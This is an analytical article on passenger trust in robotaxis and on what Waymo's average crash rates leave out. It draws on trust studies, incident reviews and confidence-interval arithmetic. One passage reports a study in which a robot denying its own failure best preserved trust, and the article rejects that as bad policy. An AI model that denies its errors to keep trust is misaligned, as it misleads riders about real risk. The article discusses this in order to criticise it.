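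Some participants first watched a video about the dangers of automated cars, some watched one about their benefits, and the rest watched neither. The video about benefits included the claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which is a misreading of NHTSA's survey. These introductory videos strongly affected trust at first, but they made no significant difference to trust after the rides. Watching a single ride on video evidently outweighed the statistics, although it gives far less information about how often such cars crash. The trust questions were about the drive participants had just watched, so relying on that drive was not necessarily a mistake, but it would be one if they used the same impression to decide whether to ride at all.

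The researchers also asked about 19 emotions and estimated how much of the difference in trust those emotions explained. A group they labeled confidence accounted for 47% of it, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. Each share came from a separate model, so the shares can't be added together. The confidence figure is probably inflated because that group included "confident" and "secure", which mean nearly the same thing as trusting. Participants also rated their emotions and trust at the same time, so the study can't show which came first. Still, a stuck car that injures nobody can make people anxious and angry, and those feelings may affect whether they ride again more than any estimate of risk does.

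### Errors in what the car tells passengers

Wrong explanations can reduce people's trust in an automated car even when it drives perfectly. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people in the United States watched simulated driving videos lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene the car braked for a pedestrian, and the explanation was correct, gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), or gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason (merging right because of a cyclist).

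| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people thought less of the same driving when the car explained it wrongly. Confidence fell further when the car described an action that would have caused a crash. It is reasonable to infer worse driving from a wrong explanation if the software that drives the car also writes the explanations, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist now may make a worse mistake later. The inference is much weaker if a separate program writes them. Passengers can't tell which kind of system a car uses, so companies should tell them.

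Participants saw the correct and incorrect versions of the same scenes, which probably made the errors easy to spot. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system's wrong explanations. A plausible but wrong explanation may therefore leave trust too high, while an obviously wrong one may lower it more than the car's driving justifies.

Other in-car faults have mixed effects. In *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), 30 people played a word game in a simulated driverless car that sometimes played the wrong music, got food orders wrong or gave false alerts. Participants found an unexpected event less confusing and frustrating if the reason soon became clear. The study included no driving errors and did not measure trust. *Under pressure*, a simulator study of a ransomware attack and a screen failure, measured trust and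 found no significant difference between its test conditions.

Ngo and colleagues also found that facial expressions differed between surprise, confusion and frustration, which might one day let a car detect when a passenger needs an explanation. But some participants hardly reacted, so a car that relied on facial expressions would miss some confused passengers.

### Limits of simulators and videos

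None of these experiments put anyone in physical danger. To give participants something to lose, Ebinger and colleagues told them that half their payment depended on how the rainy drive went, though everyone received the full amount. Real fear might reduce trust more, and for longer. On the other hand, the researchers made the errors easy to notice and then asked about them, whereas a passenger looking at a phone may miss an error.

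The participants were also mostly young, averaging 24 in Kaufman and colleagues' study and 25 in Avetisyan and colleagues'. Those in the driving simulator could take over, unlike robotaxi passengers. Deng and He interviewed people who had taken real rides, and criticise studies that hide a human driver from the passenger because such drivers can't reproduce how a robotaxi drives. But interviews about remembered rides can't measure how much one error changed anyone's trust. The best evidence would be regular riders' trust ratings before and after real errors, along with records of whether they booked again, which companies have and could publish.

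### Do people judge machines more harshly?

When a person and a machine share the driving, people tend to be more lenient towards the machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, for example by overriding a correct decision, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, people blamed the machine less if one driver was human and the other a machine.

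In a real crash, the driver and the automated system can both miss the same hazard. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) quotes Tesla's statement about a crash in which neither the driver nor Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, noticed the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, one of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, warns that the public and perhaps the courts may be too lenient with manufacturers, and that regulators might have to compensate.

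These results don't carry over to robotaxis, which have no human driver on board to share the blame. However, in a study cited by Kaufman and colleagues, an automated car's own errors damaged trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road.

People also demand more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people and estimated that they would tolerate the risk of automated cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo reports that its cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, which would meet the lower demand but not the higher one.

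Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attribute people's high safety demands for automated cars partly to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when a machine does better. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

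It can be reasonable for passengers to want an automated car to be much safer than the average driver, because most people can be safer than average if a few drivers are very dangerous. If nine drivers out of ten have 3 injury crashes per million miles and the tenth has 11, the average is 3.8, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A careful, sober driver may therefore take on more risk by switching to a car that is only slightly safer than average.

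Loss of control is also a reasonable worry. Drivers can slow down in fog or stop when tired, while a passenger has to accept the software's choices. Some of Deng and He's interviewees were anxious about this, and some disliked leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine. However, passengers in ordinary taxis also give up control, so this is a reason to compare robotaxis with one's own driving, but not to hold them to a higher standard than taxi drivers.

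The newness of automated cars can justify a margin of safety too, because their software changes and a good record may not apply to the next release. A mistake by one robotaxi also counts against the rest of its fleet, which shares its software. But a hundredfold margin is hard to defend, because waiting for it would allow crashes that a car that was much safer, but not a hundred times safer, would prevent.

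### Overtrust after a long run without trouble

Driver assistance is the best-studied case of people coming to trust automation too much. If a system makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles on average, a driver has about a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000 miles. Each uneventful mile makes it more tempting to look away, so drivers can end up supervising a more reliable system less closely and being less likely to catch an error when it happens.

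In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), participants supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. These drivers apparently saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

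People may rely too much on an automated car even when they know about a particular error. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. According to the NTSB, he had complained that the car had veered towards the same place on earlier trips. A game was active on his phone when the car crashed, and the NTSB attributed his failure to respond partly to overreliance on Autopilot.

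People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. In a study that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as a system's ability changes.

Overtrust has different consequences in a robotaxi because the passenger isn't supervising. Sleeping through the trip doesn't make a crash more likely, but a rider who stops wearing a seat belt is in more danger if one happens. A long run of good rides may also lead someone to book in weather they would once have avoided. Undertrust can be just as harmful if it leads a tired person to drive home instead of taking a robotaxi.

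### Bringing trust closer to the risk

Telling people beforehand what a car can't do is easy, but the evidence that it helps is discouraging. Warnings did not prevent the crashes on the test track, and the introductory videos in Avetisyan and colleagues' study had no significant effect on trust after the rides. The warnings and videos gave general information. A message about the trip someone is booking, such as "This route passes night-time road works", might work better because the passenger can act on it at once, but none of these studies tested such a message.

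Honest explanations help restore trust after something goes wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated their trust in a robot that refused to do something. Trust fell, then recovered to 7.89 among those given an explanation and 6.21 among the others. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) found that long explanations repaired trust best after a delivery robot failed.

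They also found that denying the failure was best at preventing a loss of trust. That would be a bad policy for a robotaxi company, because the rider would go on trusting a car that had just made a mistake. Apologies have a milder version of this problem. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology and a sad face on a robot's screen restored 44% of the trust lost in one construction task and 38% in another, though neither gave people any reason to expect fewer failures. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that trust repair should be judged by people's later choices as well as their immediate reactions, since a pleasant conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves. A useful explanation would therefore tell the passenger what went wrong and whether the company has fixed it.

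A car could warn passengers when its software is unsure, for example about whether water ahead is too deep to drive through. These warnings help only if the stated confidence is accurate, so that about 900 of every 1,000 predictions made with 90% confidence come true. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking robots' confidence against their observed accuracy. Even if the confidence is accurate, passengers would get no warning of errors the software makes with high confidence.

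Developers may also be reluctant to show uncertainty because doing so makes people trust the car less. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with 122 people in which trust fell after system malfunctions, but also after the car merely asked the driver to take over. Lower trust may be right at that moment, but it is harmful if people then avoid the system on roads it handles well. Warnings can also do harm if passengers hear so many that they stop listening.

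**Refusing trips.** Of the four, only refusing to drive in bad conditions reduces the risk even if passengers' trust still doesn't match it, because nobody has to judge a flooded road if the app won't offer the trip. Waymo has done this by pausing service in places at risk of flooding. It works only if the company knows about the hazard in time, which is the weakness Koopman identified in Waymo's quick fixes. It may also encourage overtrust, because riders could take an accepted booking as proof that the route is safe.

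The robot experiment suggests that people would forgive a refusal more readily if they knew the reason, though it did not involve robotaxis. Some riders will still try to get around a refusal. In a study Feng cites, passengers rated a car's conversation favourably while trying to persuade it to speed after it had refused. Companies should therefore enforce refusals through the booking system rather than let passengers negotiate with the car.

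## What do average crash rates leave out?

Published crash rates average over all of a fleet's miles, most of them on dry roads, so a rider deciding whether to book during a flood warning can't use them to judge how risky a robotaxi is in a flood. They also count only collisions, so a robotaxi that drives up a closed freeway lane without hitting anything doesn't raise its company's rate. The averages are still the best evidence of how often the cars hurt people, but passengers and regulators also need other figures, and companies publish few of them.

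### A small share of the miles

A crash rate is a weighted average. If a fleet drives a share *s* of its miles in each condition, and has a crash rate *r* in that condition, then

average rate = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

where the shares add up to 1. A very dangerous condition barely affects the average if its share is small enough.

As an invented example, suppose that a fleet drives 0.1% of its miles on flooded roads, where its risk is 50 times as high as elsewhere, and that it is 82% safer than the average human driver everywhere else. On a scale where the human average is 1, its risk is 0.18 on other roads and 0.18 × 50 = 9 on flooded ones. Its overall risk is 0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 9, or about 0.19, so it is 81% safer than the average human driver overall even though its risk on flooded roads is nine times the human average.

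Human drivers also crash more on flooded roads. If their risk there is five times their average, the robotaxi is 1.8 times as dangerous as a person in the same water, but if it is 20 times their average, the robotaxi is 55% safer. This comparison is the relevant one for a rider who would otherwise drive through the flood, while a rider who could stay at home should consider that the robotaxi's risk in the flood is nine times the human average.

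If the example held for Waymo's 271.3 million miles and 182 injury crashes, about 9 of those crashes would have happened on 271,000 flooded miles, where average human drivers would have had about one. Nine crashes spread over several cities and years would be easy to miss unless someone had recorded the flooding each time.

The average can also change even if the cars drive no better or worse. If the fleet expanded to rainier cities and drove 1% of its miles on flooded roads, it would be 73% safer than human drivers overall, down from 81%.

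Compared with human drivers, robotaxis may do worst in conditions that people find easy, because human risk doesn't rise there. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, says that about 95% of automated cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for human drivers. His figure doesn't measure the risk per mile in those situations, but it suggests that bad weather isn't the only condition for which crash rates are worth reporting separately.

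### Dangerous acts without a collision

When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts only crashes that involved contact with the Waymo car, because police records list only vehicles that hit something or were hit. The resulting crash rate leaves out the 24 reported entries into construction zones in 2026 and the 26 school-bus violations that schools counted in Austin and Atlanta, none of which is known to have led to a collision.

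Crash rate comparisons can leave out even a serious crash if nothing touches the automated car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although the car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but more than two minutes after the Waymo stopped, an SUV tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck. Nothing touched the Waymo, but the pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

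The same rule excludes crashes that human drivers cause without being hit, so the rule is fair if people and robotaxis cause such crashes equally often. Robotaxis may cause more of them because they are more likely to stop in a lane of moving traffic, but nobody has published a count for either group.

Hard braking can also injure people without a crash. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites workplace-safety records obtained by TechCrunch that list dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. A passenger could be hurt the same way without affecting the crash rate.

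The rate also leaves out most stranded cars. In Wuhan, for example, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, no crash database will include the death.

### Freeways, software versions and missing mileage

Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues both cover surface streets. The IIHS study covers years when driverless Waymos did not use freeways. Neither comparison shows how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways, where Waymos later drove into closed lanes. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas the IIHS studied.

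Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads. This is a good reason not to compare Waymo with a national average, but a weaker objection to Waymo's own benchmark, which is weighted towards the areas its cars use.

Waymo and IIHS both pool data from all software versions. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because the next one could make the cars much worse. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version weakens the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions of other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

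Waymo's crash rate, pooled across software releases, shows what its cars have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the software they received last week. Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so a release that stayed in use for eight weeks would cover 16 million miles at that pace. At Waymo's average rates, it would have about 11 injury crashes, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out. But it would have only about 0.2 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and a release that made those ten times as common would still have a 17% chance of causing none in the eight weeks. Discarding the old miles altogether would waste information, because successive releases probably share most of their behaviour.

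For other companies, there is often no average crash rate because, as IIHS points out, they must report crashes but not miles driven. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their launch in Austin, but an IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's services to draw conclusions.

### CNN's review of incidents

CNN's 2026 analysis looked beyond crash reports and found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. CNN's reporters went through government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). Waymo's cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians or obstructed emergency crews in some of the incidents. City leaders in Austin said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting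 in March. HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary of the same investigation, also mentions red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

CNN also examined about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported from January 2025 to April 2026. In most of them, the Waymo did not seem to be at fault. None of the crashes in which it did seem to be at fault led to an injury classed as serious.

The two findings are compatible because most of the alleged incidents would never appear in a crash rate. The incidents can't be used to calculate a separate rate, because CNN gathered them from complaints and videos, and people are more likely to film a robotaxi running a red light than a human driver doing the same. A similar search for human drivers' offences in the same cities would have produced a far longer list, but those drivers would also have covered far more miles.

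Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. The fraction is probably tiny, but a regulator would need to know it for each kind of incident. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advises governments on automated vehicles, sees the incidents as early warnings. That seems the best use for them, since a list of odd failures can show where to look for problems before anyone is hurt.

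### Which crashes count

Crash counts depend heavily on what people and companies have to report. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any contact to NHTSA. Drivers generally have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported.

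Raw crash counts can be misleading. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 in 2026 by early October. But Waymo's driverless miles in Los Angeles rose from about 5 million in 2024 to about 62 million between January 2025 and June 2026. So although yearly crashes tripled, the rate fell from roughly 14 crashes per million miles in 2024 to at most 6.5 afterwards. Some of that fall may come from the looser reporting rule or from crashes with a test driver aboard in 2024, so it doesn't prove that the cars improved.

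Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes assumes that people fail to report 32% of them. The company acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate an interval for it, so the published intervals don't include this uncertainty. This uncertainty would matter more if Waymo's advantage were smaller. The reduction in injury crashes would be 78% if people failed to report only 15% of them, and 87% if they failed to report half.

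Comparisons can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company reports every crash one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

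### Empty cars

Robotaxis often travel empty between passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in reportable crashes had nobody inside. Crashes with empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars.

Jang estimated how much empty driverless cars affect comparisons of crash severity. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 65.6% of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28.1% of those involving driverless cars, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share that injured someone rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to about 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

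Waymo would probably have kept most of its safety advantage if all its cars had been occupied. If Jang's shares applied to those cars, injury crashes would have been about 1.56 times as common (0.438 ÷ 0.281). The rate would have risen from 0.67 to 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the human benchmark. The 72% is only a rough estimate, because Jang's sample includes other companies and trips with passengers may use different streets at different hours. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

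The public benefits when a car that crashes is empty and no one is hurt, but a passenger's own car is never empty, so the lower estimate is closer to what a passenger should use.

### How little the death figures show

By October 2026, the Los Angeles Times had listed three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. One was in San Francisco in January 2025, one in Arizona later that year and one in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

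When Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a simple comparison for Zipper. Waymo's rate was one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the record of American drivers overall, who cover about 80 million miles per death. But these rates use different units. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. Teoh and colleagues found that human-driven vehicles in Waymo's areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. By that measure, Waymo's record was slightly better than the human one.

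Neither comparison means much with so few deaths. If fatal crashes happen independently, observing two gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number. The table applies the same method to three totals.

| Waymo's driverless miles | Fatal crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0 | 1.1 | 0 to 3.3 |
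| 127 million | 2 | 2.8 | 0.09 to 2.6 |
| 271 million | 2 | 6.0 | 0.04 to 1.2 |

The data up to June 2026 are compatible with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. The Dallas crash happened later, in a city not included in Waymo's published mileage. If the fleet had driven 300 million miles by then, three fatal crashes would give a range from 91% fewer than human drivers to about 30% more.

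The number of miles needed depends on the size of the difference. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, the interval would typically exclude equal rates after about 730 million miles. If it were only 20% lower, that would take more than 4 billion. Koopman once told ABC15, a Phoenix television station, that it might take a billion miles to know whether the cars were safer, and later told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

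Waymo instead groups deaths with serious injuries and reports a 95% reduction in the two combined. This is encouraging, because most measures that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, but it doesn't settle whether deaths have fallen too. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes of human-driven cars if passengers feel safe enough to skip the seat belt. In the IIHS data, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos had at least one unbelted passenger.

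### Why the averages still matter

The number of injury crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and reports of strange incidents don't change that difference. Any injury crashes on surface streets that floods, closed lanes or bad software releases contributed to are already among Waymo's 182, so a hidden condition can't have contributed to more than that. Even if all 182 had happened in one rare condition, the total would be the same.

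Injury crashes are also rarer in every category Waymo publishes and in all five places, so a single flaw in the data is unlikely to explain all of the reductions. The IIHS data are less uniform. Crashes with cyclists were 1.19 times as common for Waymo as for human drivers, but there were only three of these crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

The most serious crashes don't seem to show a hidden pattern of bad driving either. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. These descriptions come from Waymo, but a rear-end collision would be hard to invent because police and insurers also see it.

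Memorable incidents can mislead at least as badly as averages. A Waymo chased by police along a closed freeway made national news, while drunk-driving crashes killed about 32 Americans a day in 2024, mostly without national coverage. In FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, an Austin police lieutenant says of the cars' failures that "One incident is too many". Applying that standard to human drivers would mean closing the roads. It makes more sense as a standard for when to investigate, because the cars share software, and one car's software failure suggests that others will repeat it.

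The case for relying on average crash rates is convincing for crashes that have already happened, but much weaker for harm without contact and for rare events that could involve hundreds of cars at once. If no such rare event has happened in 271 million miles, the most we can say with 95% confidence is that they happen less than about once every 90 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet drives in months.

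A lower crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer injuries overall, since robotaxis may add traffic. At Waymo's rates, total injury crashes fall if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. That seems likely, but around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. If half of its miles replace human ones, each million miles prevents about 1.2 injury crashes, compared with 3.1 if all of them do.

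### What to measure as well

Five additions would fill most of these gaps, and each needs data that companies or governments don't yet publish in a usable form.

| Addition | What it would reveal | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rates by condition | Risk concentrated in a few miles | Crashes and miles by road type, light, weather and occupancy, for robotaxis and people | Few crashes in each condition |
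| Near-miss and rule-breaking rates | Dangerous acts that end without contact | Each violation and each occasion for one, from car logs and roadside cameras | Companies may define a near miss differently |
| Measures of surprise | Driving that other people don't expect | Recorded movements of robotaxis and the vehicles around them | Unexpected driving is not always dangerous |
| Counts of clustered events | Many cars failing for one reason | Time, place, software version and cause of each failure | Large clusters are rare |
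| Judging incidents one by one | Behaviour that would be unacceptable in a person | Video, software logs and remote staff's actions | Depends on which incidents become public |

Reporting crash rates by condition would directly address the weighted-average problem. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month, by location and by whether a human was supervising, which would also allow comparisons between software releases. Companies would need to report mileage by light and weather as well. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but without night-time mileage nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars are worse at night or just drive more then.

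Near misses and violations are more common than crashes, so they give an earlier warning. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often the cars faced the same situation. Waymo's 20 school-bus violations in Austin would be a 1% failure rate if its cars had met 2,000 stopped buses, and 0.01% if they had met 200,000. Cameras on the buses could provide the same figures for human drivers. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill did not pass, according to SFist. Californian police can now cite the companies, but citations would miss some violations.

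**Surprise** could be compared between robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets, because a robotaxi's sensors also record the drivers around it, and one model could score both. Outsiders would need much more than the short recordings Waymo has released. A low score would not prove that the car was careful. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica had approached at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and a model trained on ordinary traffic might have given that approach a very low score.

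Clusters of failures are easy to quantify if companies publish dates. In Koopman's timeline of the spring freeway failures, all 13 entries fell on three days out of 38. If the failures were independent and happened at a steady rate, the variance of the daily count would roughly equal its mean, but it is between five and six times the mean. The exact ratio means little, because the period starts and ends with a failure and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of it. Still, an average of one entry every three days would not show the clustering at all.

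Judging incidents one by one is closest to Koopman's broader view of safety, which includes specific unsafe behaviour as well as the net number of people hurt. He wrote in a reply to a reader of his newsletter that it will take years to learn the net effect, and that society will meanwhile compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He concedes that this may not be the best method on purely utilitarian grounds, but thinks the public will demand it.

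One way to apply his view would be to ask whether a licensed driver would be fined or found negligent for doing the same thing. By that test, passing a stopped school bus is a failure even if no child is near. The test also allows for bad luck, since nobody would blame a driver who is rear-ended at a red light. It would work best with a complete record of incidents, because otherwise people would judge the cars by the incidents that someone happened to film.
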